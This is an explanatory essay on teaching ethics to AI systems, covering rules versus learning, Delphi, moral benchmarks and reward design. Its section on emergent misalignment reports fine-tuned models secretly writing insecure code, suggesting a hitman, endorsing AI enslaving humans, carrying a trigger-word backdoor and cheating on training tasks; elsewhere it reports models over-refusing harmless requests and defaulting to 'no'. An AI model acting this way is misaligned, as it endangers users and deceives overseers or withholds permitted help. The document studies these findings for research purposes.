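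*A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* argues that designers should prefer rules where the ethical answers are fairly uncontroversial, as with the rule about payment. Rules work less well when several good ones conflict, or when following them requires forecasting every consequence. In an interview in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Colin Allen said there is not enough time to calculate all the consequences of an action, so a moral agent also needs ready dispositions to act. A nurse with a bleeding patient relies on such dispositions.

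van Otterlo (2018), in *From Algorithmic Black Boxes to Adaptive White Boxes*, proposes a hybrid. Designers would write a profession's existing code of ethics into a program and let the system learn only what the code leaves open. He demonstrates the kind of program he has in mind with a driverless car that must either hit a wall and kill its passenger or drive on and kill everyone in front of it. The program assigns −30 to the passenger's death, −10 to each pedestrian's and −20 to a baby's. With three pedestrians and a baby on the road, driving on scores

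3 × (−10) + (−20) = −50

so the car hits the wall. If the passenger's death counted as −60, the car would drive on. Anyone can see these numbers and object to them, as with the written norms for mortgages. But someone still has to choose the numbers, or the data from which the system learns them, and van Otterlo remarks that whoever chooses a reward function has great power.

### Judgement, conduct and reasons

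A system might judge cases as people do, act on those judgements, or act on them for the right reasons. These are separate achievements.

Suppose the hospital's nurses write very short notes about the sickest patients, because they have no time for more, and longer notes about sprained ankles. From their past decisions, the network learns to treat a short note as a sign of urgency. It chooses the same patient as a panel of experienced nurses in 95 of 100 test pairs, so its judgement looks good. The hospital then lets it run the queue, and the sickest patients see a doctor first, so its conduct is good too.

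The length of a note has no bearing on who needs a doctor, and no nurse would accept it as a reason, but the network relied on it to give the accepted answers. If the hospital introduces a form that makes all notes equally long, the network may leave a man with a heart attack in the waiting room.

Good judgement can also fail to lead to good conduct. A language model might answer every question in a triage exam correctly, but call the easiest cases first when running the queue, because its developers trained it to get through as many patients per hour as possible. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (July 2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar calls the ability to judge well analytical competence and the ability to act well practical competence, and points out that people can have either without the other. Someone may know what is right and not feel like doing it, while someone who reasons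 badly about ethics may do the right thing by instinct. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar write in *Beyond Verdicts* that language models' understanding of morality far exceeds their moral behaviour, so a good exam result is weak evidence of how a model will act.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini et al., *Nature*, February 2026) defines moral performance as the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The triage network has performance without competence. OKDIARIO's *El gran problema no es que la IA mienta* compares this to a student copying the right answer from a neighbour.

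Defenders of black boxes in medicine could reply that patients only care about getting the right place in the queue. That reply holds as long as new patients and their notes resemble those in the test. Haas and colleagues argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a model will also behave well when it is used at scale, in situations nobody tested.

In this sense, acting for the right reasons does not require consciousness, and an auditor can test for it by querying the system. Write r for the morally relevant facts of a case, u for the irrelevant ones and f(r, u) for the system's decision. A system that responds to the right reasons should satisfy two conditions:

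f(r, u) = f(r, u′) for any change in the irrelevant facts

f(r, u) ≠ f(r′, u) when the relevant facts change enough to call for a different decision

An auditor can lengthen the note about the heart attack without changing the symptoms, and see whether the patient moves down the queue. She can also replace the heart attack with a sprained ankle, keeping the note the same length, and see whether his place changes. The triage network fails both tests. Passing them would not prove competence, because she can test only the irrelevant facts she thinks of, and people sometimes disagree about which facts are relevant.

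Context makes the sorting harder. Joshua May, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, gives the example of lying to a spouse, which is usually wrong but acceptable when planning a surprise party. Whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday never matters. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the *Nature* paper also cites a study in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same moral question, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or answer briefly in their own words.

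Haas and colleagues also want unfamiliar test cases, because a model may have seen the standard dilemmas and their answers in training. This is part of what they call the facsimile problem, the possibility that a model imitates moral reasoning without understanding it. In one of their cases, a man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. This superficially resembles incest but raises different moral considerations. A model that condemns it as incest may be reacting to words that usually accompany a taboo.

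### How close language models come

May does not believe that current AI systems have moral competence. Lazar thinks the best models probably reason about moral problems better than the median person. Their claims are partly about different things, since most of Lazar's evidence concerns how well models analyse a written case.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked people and language models to analyse short moral cases, and had human judges compare the answers without knowing who wrote them. Lazar recounts that the judges rated the models' answers at least as highly as people's, but that the models did worse when the researchers added irrelevant detail. The study used only twelve cases. In a later study with 1,000 cases, Lazar's group found that irrelevant detail no longer stopped leading models from picking out the morally relevant facts. He admits that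 the test may be too easy to separate good models from very good ones.

*MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) presents a benchmark that scores a model's reasoning as well as its conclusion. Philosophers wrote detailed marking criteria for each case, and Lazar reports that the best models met roughly 60–70% of them. It is hard to say whether that is poor, because nobody had measured how people would do on the same task. When Lazar's group gave models the instructions the philosophers had received and asked them to write the criteria instead, the models' scores rose to as much as 89%.

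A written case leaves out much of the difficulty of ethical judgement, because whoever reduces a night in an emergency department to a paragraph has already decided which facts matter. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that test the ethics of language models and found only one that clearly required the model to pick out the relevant facts from a raw stream of information. About half the papers asked models to justify their answers, but none of the 69 checked whether the justifications were the real basis for the answers. The research therefore offers hardly any direct evidence that models give the right answers for the right reasons.

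Lazar also reports an experiment in which models' behaviour was worse than their judgement. His group asked models to help people get round rules that were unjust, illegitimate or absurd, when helping would harm nobody, and also made requests that a model should refuse. OpenAI's GPT models refused both kinds of request at nearly the same high rate, while xAI's Grok was willing to help with many of both. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better. Lazar thinks the models can recognise a bad rule, so he blames the way developers train them to follow rules.

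### From approval to rightness

Developers who want to teach ethics from human judgements usually assume that a learning system can pick up any regular pattern from enough examples, that people's moral judgements follow such a pattern, and that people are the best source of information about right and wrong. They conclude that a system that has learned to judge as people do has learned what is right.

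Part of the argument is sound, because the triage network did learn to agree with nurses. But the conclusion also depends on the doubtful assumptions that what people approve of is right and that there is one set of judgements to learn.

*If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent* (Seeamber and Badea, 2023) connects the first assumption to a question in Plato's *Euthyphro*. Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. With machines, people take the place of the gods. If an act is right because people approve of it, a system that predicts approval perfectly cannot be wrong. But many societies approved of slavery, and a system trained on their judgements would have learned to label it as right.

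A system that predicts people's answers to mathematical questions would likewise reproduce their mistakes. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents. A system trained on their answers would give the same answer, although the correct one is 5 cents.

Ethics, unlike mathematics, has no accepted way to check an answer independently of what people think. *Limitations of Computational Morality* argues that developers cannot just copy the thinking of moral experts, because there is no agreed standard for recognising when the experts are right. Someone could defend learning from human judgements on the grounds that, if nothing beyond them makes an act right, they are all a machine could learn. It would still matter which judgements the machine learned, because people revise their first reactions when they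 learn more or notice a contradiction. A quick click on a survey can therefore differ from a view that someone has thought through.

Quick approval also depends on factors unrelated to ethics. Participants in *A moral Turing test* read justifications for moral choices, some written by people and some by language models. They were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had. Text length and typing errors also influenced agreement. A system that learned from such ratings could learn to write at the length raters prefer. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* notes that models trained to match users' beliefs have begun to favour pleasing answers over true ones.

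The hospital algorithm that learned to predict cost was a poor guide to illness for the same kind of reason. Approval, like cost, is a label that developers can collect easily and that often correlates with what they really want. It is a good guide to questions on which nearly everyone agrees after some thought, such as whether a triage nurse should take bribes, but a worse guide to the hard cases, where developers most want help.

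### Whose judgements to learn

Even if approval were a perfect guide to rightness, people approve of different things. Seeamber and Badea report that in the Moral Machine, an online survey about unavoidable accidents, respondents in Western countries were more likely than those in Eastern countries to favour saving the young over the old. A model can learn one side of such a disagreement from its training data. In one analysis, the moral principles of Delphi, a model trained on people's moral judgements, matched liberal Western views.

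Developers could combine everyone's judgements, but the result depends on how they do it. Suppose 55% of people would treat the younger of two equally sick patients first, and 45% the older. If a system always gives the most common answer, it will choose the younger patient in all of 1,000 such cases. This agrees with a randomly chosen person 55% of the time. If the system instead chose the younger patient at random in 55% of cases, it would agree with such a person only

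0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5%

of the time. A developer who aims for the most agreement will therefore turn a narrow majority into a fixed rule, and the older patient will always wait.

Majorities can also contradict themselves. Suppose a hospital asks 90 members of staff to rank three patients. Thirty of them care most about urgency, thirty about the chance of recovery and thirty about how long each patient has waited:

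| Staff | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Ann | Ben | Cal |
| 30 | Ben | Cal | Ann |
| 30 | Cal | Ann | Ben |

Sixty people would treat Ann before Ben, sixty would treat Ben before Cal, and sixty would treat Cal before Ann. Each person's ranking is consistent, but a system that learned the majority's answer for each pair could not use those answers to decide whom to treat first.

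Snoswell and colleagues conclude that developers should stop looking for a single right answer in most moral cases. They would ask machines to be reasonable, as people in a diverse society ask of each other. A reasonable system reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. It should also let the community it serves steer it within that range, though someone still has to decide where the range ends. On this view, two hospitals could weigh waiting time differently, but neither could let patients buy a place in the queue.

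Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, argues that when a system affects many people with conflicting interests, society has to agree on how to trade one value against another, such as privacy against security, and on who benefits and who bears the harms. For example, driverless cars that protect their passengers more may put pedestrians at greater risk, and pedestrians have no say in which car someone buys. Rahwan thinks a human supervisor is enough when everyone shares the goal, as when a pilot watches over an autopilot. He sums up his proposal as human-in-the-loop control plus a social contract.

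He compares this with speed limits. A government could prevent every road accident by setting the limit at zero, but nobody wants that, so regulators look for a balance the public accepts and adjust it as they learn. Doing the same for an algorithm would require the public to state its expectations in a form engineers can use, and someone to measure the harm to third parties and check whether the system keeps to the agreement.

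Rahwan and his co-authors tried to collect such expectations with a survey about driverless cars, which had recorded over 30 million decisions by 2017. But a large survey does not amount to an agreement. Seeamber and Badea note that people's stated preferences differ from what they do in real life, and the same person may want different things in different roles. van Otterlo describes research in which people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, and wanted others to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protected their passengers no matter what.

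At present the developer makes many of these choices. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, uses the term "moral compression" for turning many people's conflicting moral views into a principle, label or score that a company can use in training. Developers need to do something like this because a training program cannot use an unresolved argument, but whoever writes the principle also decides which disagreements to take into account.

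A hospital could follow Rahwan's proposal on a small scale by asking patients as well as nurses how much waiting time should count, publishing the answer, and regularly checking whether the queue matches it. It would have to ask again from time to time, because technology can change what people accept, as smartphones did with privacy.

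## Teaching ethics with supervised learning

A hospital can use people's moral judgements as labels for supervised learning. Its developers write short descriptions of situations, ask people to label each one as acceptable or wrong, and train a model to predict the labels. These labels record people's opinions, unlike the labels for the bank's loan model, which recorded whether borrowers had repaid.

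Suppose five annotators consider whether a nurse may tell a frightened patient that a risky operation is routine. Three say this is wrong and two say it is acceptable. If the developers keep only the majority answer, the label is "wrong". All five annotators say that a nurse may not take bribes, so that label is "wrong" too. The model cannot learn from these labels that the annotators disagreed about the lie, or why.

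The label also depends on which five people the developers happened to ask. If 60% of all possible annotators think the lie is wrong, the chance that at least three out of five will call it acceptable is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

Nearly a third of such panels would therefore produce the opposite label, so a model that always gave the population's majority view would match the labels on cases like this only 68% of the time.

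Developers can preserve the split by training on all five answers. If p is the probability that the model gives to "wrong", the average loss is

−(3 ln p + 2 ln(1 − p)) / 5

which is lowest at p = 0.6. With the majority label alone, the loss is −ln p, which is lowest at p = 1, so training pushes the model towards a certainty that the annotators did not have.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published ETHICS, an early dataset, in 2020. It covers justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday moral judgement, and largely avoids disputes over the right answer by using clear-cut cases. Clear cases give more reliable labels, but a good score on them is weak evidence of how a model will handle a disputed case, such as lying to a patient.

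### Delphi and its moral textbook

The best-known experiment of this kind is Delphi, a model from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. According to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), the institute released it on 14 October 2021 as a paper and a public web demo, and social media users began posting its answers almost immediately. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, gives the full account.

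The researchers took their method from the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 he proposed that a philosopher could present many people with moral cases and look for patterns in their judgements. Delphi's equivalent is the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements drawn from four existing datasets:

| Source | Judgements | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Rules of thumb for everyday situations |
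| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Online posts that may express prejudice |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Clear-cut everyday situations |

A program generated some of the 1.7 million judgements by altering existing ones. For example, it turned the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and labelled the new statement as one to disagree with. It also combined actions with different contexts and varied the punctuation and wording.

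The researchers started with UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5-11B that already had extra training on common-sense questions. They chose it because moral judgements often depend on ordinary facts. For example, judging a suggestion that a child should touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what electricity does. They then trained UNICORN on the Norm Bank to give a short verdict, such as "it's rude", on any situation a user described.

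Delphi's answers agreed with crowdworkers' judgements on 92.8% of held-out examples from the Norm Bank. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 60.2%, or 82.8% with sample answers in its prompt, and GPT-4 scored 79.5% without samples. The comparison favours Delphi because it was trained on examples from the same datasets as the test. Delphi still scored 86.9% when trained on only 0.1% of the examples (fewer than 2,000), which suggests that the underlying model had already learned most of the relevant patterns from other text.

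Delphi could take some account of context. It called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations to test this. When an added detail shifted people's judgement, Delphi's shifted in the same direction every time, though it matched the size of the shift in only 74.5% of cases.

Researchers have also used Delphi to guide other systems, for example to keep agents from taking harmful actions in text-based games. In one experiment, a story generator produced several candidates for the next sentence, and Delphi selected the most morally positive one. Human raters scored these stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher for prosocial content than the strongest alternatives, with no loss in writing quality. Delphi, which is also a black box, serves here as an external control on the story generator.

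### Failures and repairs

Delphi sometimes made mistakes that people rarely make, particularly on unusual questions such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs. It also reflected the views of its annotators, who were mostly educated white Americans. For example, it called eating with the left hand in India normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

To measure bias, the researchers combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, or about 105. For groups defined by wealth or class, the figure was about 6%. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall rate fell to 0.2%. The first wording could be read as a claim about what the law in some country allows, so the test may partly measure how Delphi interprets a sentence.

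The researchers tried two repairs. For the first, they collected 78,131 questions that users had asked the demo, many of them about race or gender, and had at least three annotators check each answer. Further training on these reduced the 1.3% to 0.7%.

The second, Delphi-Hybrid, followed Rawls's later view that principles of justice should also correct people's judgements. Given "mass genocide for the greater good", it collects Delphi's verdicts on the whole phrase, on paraphrases and on parts such as "achieve a greater good". It adds verdicts from written rules such as "do not kill". A program then looks for the largest set of verdicts that don't contradict each other and takes a majority vote among them. Here it concludes that the act is wrong, and a developer can see which verdicts the program discarded. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult questions from the demo and fell by 2.0% on the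 Norm Bank.

For those difficult questions, five annotators judged each case, and the majority judgment counted as the correct answer. The researchers reported results separately for unanimous and split cases. This is better than hiding the disagreement, but an answer that matches only three of the five annotators still counts as fully correct.

### The case against predicting moral judgements

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), Talat, Blix and colleagues argue that better accuracy would not make a system like Delphi safe. They hold that any system that produces moral verdicts sets norms, whatever its makers intend. Delphi's developers described it as a model of what people think, but an output such as "it's wrong" is guidance on how to act, unlike a survey result showing that 60% of people disapprove of a lie.

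Their second objection is that averaging moral opinions does not make the result correct. When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, the average came very close because the ox had a real weight and individual errors cancelled out. Moral opinions have no comparable quantity to measure. Talat and colleagues point out that majorities in parts of Europe hold prejudiced views of Roma people, and a model trained on those views would treat the prejudice as correct. People change such views by arguing about them, but they cannot argue with a model that gives a verdict without reasons.

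The critics also found problems in the data. Delphi answered "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is health advice rather than a moral judgment. Much of the source text came from Reddit, often from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The descriptions leave out most of the context that someone in the situation would notice. It is also unclear who should be responsible for a bad verdict. An annotator can defend her own label, but Delphi combines many people's labels into verdicts that none of them gave.

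Talat and colleagues would prefer machines that are safe without making moral judgements. A seat belt prevents injuries and needs no understanding of ethics.

Delphi's developers accepted part of this. They revised the original 2021 paper in July 2022 and gave it a more tentative title, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that they also said neither the model nor the demo was meant to give people moral advice. The 2025 paper says that Delphi predicts the judgements of US participants and that releasing the Norm Bank does not endorse them. But it rejects the idea that disagreement makes the whole project pointless, citing research in law, anthropology and psychology that found moral rules shared across many societies.

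Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* had complained that the team ignored two decades of work showing that neither rules nor examples are enough on their own. The 2025 paper cites some of that work, and Delphi-Hybrid is an attempt to combine rules with examples.

Liwei Jiang and Zeerak Talat later discussed their dispute in a joint talk, *On the Outcomes of Scientific Disagreements on Machine Morality* (2023). Jiang gave an example of how averaging moral judgments hides disagreement. If one person approves of lying to protect a friend's feelings and another disapproves, the average is neutral. The average is also neutral for two people who do not care whether someone wears a blue shirt, although they agree. Her group's next model, Kaleido, lists the values, rights and duties that count for and against an action. For the lie, it can show that honesty counts against it and well-being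 counts for it, and leave the decision to the user.

The critics are right that a verdict from Delphi works as a recommendation, and anyone who uses it to choose sentences for a story is treating it as one. The seat belt is a less convincing alternative for a chatbot. If a user asks whether to tell his wife about an affair, any answer will favour some values over others, and so will a refusal. Developers can limit which topics a chatbot discusses, but within those limits they cannot keep moral choices out of its training.

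### The judgements of newer language models

General language models readily give moral verdicts, so developers no longer need a separate model like Delphi to get them. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Such ratings measure approval, which is an imperfect guide to whether the advice is right.

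Agreement can also depend on the wording of the question. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several language models with American participants. The models showed a stronger omission bias than the participants, favouring inaction even when acting would have better consequences. Most also tended to answer "no", however the researchers phrased the dilemma.

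These two biases can produce contradictory advice. Suppose a nurse asks a model whether she should report a colleague's mistake, and it says yes in 30% of trials. When she asks instead whether she should keep quiet, it says yes in 20% of trials. The model therefore recommends reporting 30% of the time under the first wording and 80% under the second. An auditor who tested only one wording would get a precise but misleading figure.

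Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the fine-tuning that makes them into chatbots, and concluded that this fine-tuning probably caused both biases. Nobody had set out to teach those models to say no, so models can evidently learn things from fine-tuning that their developers did not intend. Developers have since replaced the models in the study, so the size of the effect may differ in current systems.

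### When narrow training changes other behaviour

A more alarming case of this came from training a model to write bad code, which Betley and colleagues first reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) added further experiments in *Nature*. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time.

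They then asked it questions that had nothing to do with code. It suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband, and claimed that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On questions chosen to reveal it, 20% of the model's answers were harmful or hostile, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. With the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%. Because of how the questions were chosen, these figures do not show how often the problem would occur in ordinary use.

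In control experiments, the effect did not appear when the model was trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a class on security. The training outputs were identical in the two insecure versions, but only the original showed an assistant secretly putting its user at risk. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the intention the examples appear to show.

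The fine-tuned model usually still refused openly harmful requests, so an auditor who tested only for refusals could have passed it. Another version had a backdoor, so the bad behaviour appeared only when a prompt contained a trigger word.

Other kinds of bad training data can have the same effect as insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on bad advice in many fields, including car maintenance, but not after training on good advice in the same fields. Other researchers found similar effects in models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. The misalignment looked easy to reverse, since training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed it in a model trained on insecure code.

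Later work gives reasons to be careful about both the damage and the repair. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. When they trained models alternately on bad and good behaviour, much of the apparently rapid recovery disappeared once they controlled for answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests eight open models on thirteen datasets and finds that two models with the same rate of bad answers can misbehave in entirely different ways.

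Researchers also disagree about why the effects of this training spread. One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training, and fine-tuning on bad conduct selects a villainous one. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how close each test question was to the training examples. After fine-tuning, closer questions drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the damage was uneven and partly predictable from the model's activity before fine-tuning.

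If distance matters this much, developers could first check for problems in the areas closest to the new training data. They would need access to the model's internal activity, and the correlation is too weak to show that any particular question is safe.

### Whether good conduct spreads too

The same mechanism might help developers if training a model on a few kinds of good behaviour also improved its other behaviour. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), using Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023. They first trained it to be helpful, with no safety training, and it gave unsafe answers to more than 90% of harmful requests.

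They then wrote four short "constitutions". Three drew on ethical theories based on consequences, duties and virtues, and the fourth described an assistant that puts human authority first. A larger language model criticised and rewrote the unsafe answers according to one constitution, and the researchers used the rewritten answers as labels. Each narrow training set had 500 ordinary helpful examples and 500 safety examples, all about either harassment or illegal acts.

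Every narrowly trained model became much safer across the whole test, which also covered weapons, cybercrime and misinformation. Even the worst gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often than before. To check that the improvement had spread, the researchers removed training examples that overlapped with certain other categories. For instance, the models trained on harassment had seen no examples classed as involving weapons.

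The choice of constitution affected how well the training spread. The virtue-based model was safest when training covered all categories, but the consequence-based model was safest after training on harassment alone. The models also tended to agree with statements of the theory behind their own constitution, though this was less clear for the model that deferred to humans. Del Pinal and colleagues take this as evidence that the training selects a character, but a model's agreement with a statement about duties is weak evidence that it will fulfil those duties.

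This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model that started out very unsafe, so it had a lot of room to improve. A model can also do well on a test of harmful requests by refusing more of them. Refusing to help with a burglary is easier than deciding which of two patients should see a doctor first, and the experiment did not test decisions like that.

### From one judgement to a whole shift

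Even a model that judges single cases well may not behave reliably over a day's work. If its decisions are independent and each is right with probability q, the chance that all n are right is qⁿ. At 92% accuracy, close to Delphi's score, the chance of getting 20 decisions right is

0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.19

| Accuracy per decision | 20 decisions all right | 100 decisions all right |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 19% | 0.02% |
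| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Real mistakes are rarely independent. A triage model might handle most patients correctly but go wrong whenever someone is too confused to describe their symptoms. It would then have more perfect shifts than the formula predicts, but it would fail those patients every time. Whether or not its mistakes are independent, a model with 92% accuracy averages 1.6 mistakes in 20 decisions, and the score does not show whether they are harmless or fatal.

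A model's actions also create situations that the annotators never saw. Once the triage model has left a man with a heart attack in the waiting room, its next decision involves a sicker man and a longer queue. The annotators labelled separate situations written in advance, so their labels may give the model little guidance on recovering from its own mistake.

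## Teaching ethics with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning lets a system meet the consequences of its own choices, which labelled cases do not. To teach ethics this way, the developer has to write a reward function that scores how well the system behaved as well as how much work it did. The simplest way is to add the two together:

total reward = task reward + w × ethical reward

The weight w determines how much ethics counts against the task.

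### A prohibition becomes a price

Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines between wards. Going through a crowded corridor is fast and earns 10, but there is a 10% chance that the robot knocks someone over. A longer way round earns 6 and harms nobody. If the ethical reward is −1 for each person hurt, the robot can expect

fast route: 10 − 0.1w

slow route: 6

The slow route is better only if 0.1w is more than 4, so w has to exceed 40. If the chance of harm is 1%, w has to exceed 400. In general, w has to exceed the difference in task reward divided by the chance of harm.

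The robot has learned to weigh the risk of knocking someone over against the benefit of a shorter route, though the designer may have meant "never knock anyone over". With the penalty w set to 100, it takes the long way when the risk is 10% and the corridor when the risk is 1%. Over 100,000 trips at 1%, it would knock over about 1,000 people and still average a reward of 9 per trip, compared with 6 for the long way.

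Accepting some risk of harm in exchange for a benefit can be reasonable, as everyone who drives a car does. But a single penalty weight is hard to set because it has to suit every combination of risk and benefit, including those the designer never considered. If the hospital raises the reward for fast delivery from 10 to 20, the weight needed to keep the robot out of the corridor at a 10% risk rises from 40 to 140. A weight of 100 used to be enough and is now too low, although nobody changed the ethical part of the reward.

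A very large weight causes a different problem. Suppose the long way also carries a 0.1% risk and w is 10,000. The expected reward is then 6 − 10 = −4 for the long way and even lower for the corridor, so the robot does best by staying in its cupboard and delivering nothing.

The robot also has to discover the risk. If the chance of hitting someone is 1% per trip, there is a 37% chance that it makes its first 100 trips through the corridor without hitting anyone, and its experience then suggests that the corridor is safe. It can only learn otherwise by hitting people, so developers prefer to train in simulation or with a shield that blocks dangerous actions. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) points out that rewarding ethical behaviour also requires classifiers that recognise events such as injuries, distress and broken social norms. Those classifiers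 would probably be black boxes too.

### Constraints, separate objectives and human example

The designer can also cap harm directly, by training the robot to collect as much reward as possible while keeping its average rate of harm at or below a limit d. If d is 5%, the best policy is to take the corridor on half of all trips. The robot then averages a reward of 8 and harms someone on 5% of trips, the most the limit allows. A common training method raises the penalty for harm when the robot exceeds the limit and lowers it when the robot is below the limit. In this example the penalty settles at 40, where the two routes are equally good.

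The designer therefore has to say how much harm is acceptable, instead of guessing a value for w. The hospital's patients could at least debate that question, whereas few of them would have a view on whether w should be 40 or 140. A limit of zero restores the prohibition and rules out every route with any known risk.

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the scores separate until somebody has seen the options. Suppose training finds four routes:

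| Route | Task reward | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 10 | 10% |
| Garden | 8.5 | 2% |
| Long way round | 6 | 0% |
| Basement | 5 | 3% |

The hospital can discard the basement, because the long way round is better on both counts. Each of the other options is best for some weight, and the garden is best for any weight between about 19 and 125. The hospital can see what it gives up with each choice, but Ecoffet and Lehman note that the method does not determine which option to use.

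Inverse reinforcement learning infers from people's behaviour the reward that would explain it. Suppose a hospital's porters take a detour, which carries a penalty of 4, when the corridor has a 10% risk of harm, but use the corridor when the risk is 1%. They act as if the penalty for harm were between 40 and 400. A robot could adopt a penalty in that range and apply it in buildings where no porter has worked. But the porters may have produced the same data because they misjudged the risk, or because they hurried while a manager was timing them.

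Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, add that recordings of people doing a particular task are expensive to collect and that people may do the task badly. They also cite an argument that the method cannot by itself learn norms that depend on earlier events, such as keeping a promise made last week.

### Experiments in small worlds

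In *Reinforcement Learning as a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) made an early proposal that allowed the agent to be uncertain about which ethical reward was correct. They treated the correct reward as a fact about the world that the agent cannot observe directly. In one of their test problems, a robot has to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire, but cannot directly observe whether the owner cares more about the object or the robot.

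Invented numbers show how this can lead the robot to ask. Suppose that going through the fire scores 10 if the owner would want it and −20 if not, and that the two are equally likely. A safe detour scores 2 and asking the owner costs 1. Going straight in scores −5 on average. Asking first scores

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 5

so the robot asks, although nobody gave it a rule about consulting people. The designer does have to list every possible ethical reward in advance with a probability for each, and the robot cannot learn a value that is missing from the list. Wu and Lin also remark that this test problem has few possible states.

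Wu and Lin wanted to spare designers from listing values at all. They assumed that most people behave ethically whatever they are doing, so that recordings of people jogging or wandering about could teach a shopping robot to help a lost child. Their method, ethics shaping, compares the agent's policy with people's behaviour in the same situation. The agent receives a penalty for an action that it chooses more often than people do, if people almost never choose it. It receives a bonus for an action that it chooses less often than people do, if people choose it very often. The size of the penalty or bonus depends on a standard measure of how far apart the two policies are:

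D = Σ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)]

Here p(a) is the probability that the agent chooses action a, and q(a) is the probability that a person does. If the agent steps on a baby in its path half the time and people do so 5% of the time, D is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.95) ≈ 0.83

and it falls to zero once the agent does so as rarely as people.

The baby comes from one of Wu and Lin's three tests, in which a robot crosses a grid of 10 by 10 squares to fetch some milk. The room has 16 babies, five of them crying. The robot gets a reward of 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other step, and the babies don't affect this reward. There are 48,620 shortest routes, so the robot has many ways to behave well with little loss of reward. With ethics shaping, it stepped on fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones. It even comforted more babies than the people it learned from did, because they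 reacted only to babies next to them while the robot planned its whole route. In two driving tests, an agent with ethics shaping hit fewer injured cats and rescued more elderly people from traffic, though the rescues slightly reduced its driving score.

The "people" in all three tests were programs following rules that Wu and Lin had written. The results therefore show that the method can recover simple rules from clean data, which is much easier than learning from real crowds. If most drivers on a road break the speed limit, the method would give an agent a bonus for speeding.

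### Ethical theories with different scales

A designer who cannot decide between ethical theories could give each one a weight according to how plausible it seems. Ecoffet and Lehman call this weight a credence, and they tested ways of combining theories on versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley is heading for a group of people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley to a track with two people on it, or stop it by pushing a large man into its path. With five people in danger, the scores are:

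| | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Duty-based theory | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Average, with equal credence | −2.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |

The utilitarian theory counts everyone who is harmed, while the duty-based theory counts only harm the agent causes and treats pushing someone as especially bad. Diverting the trolley has the best average across the two theories, although neither ranks it first.

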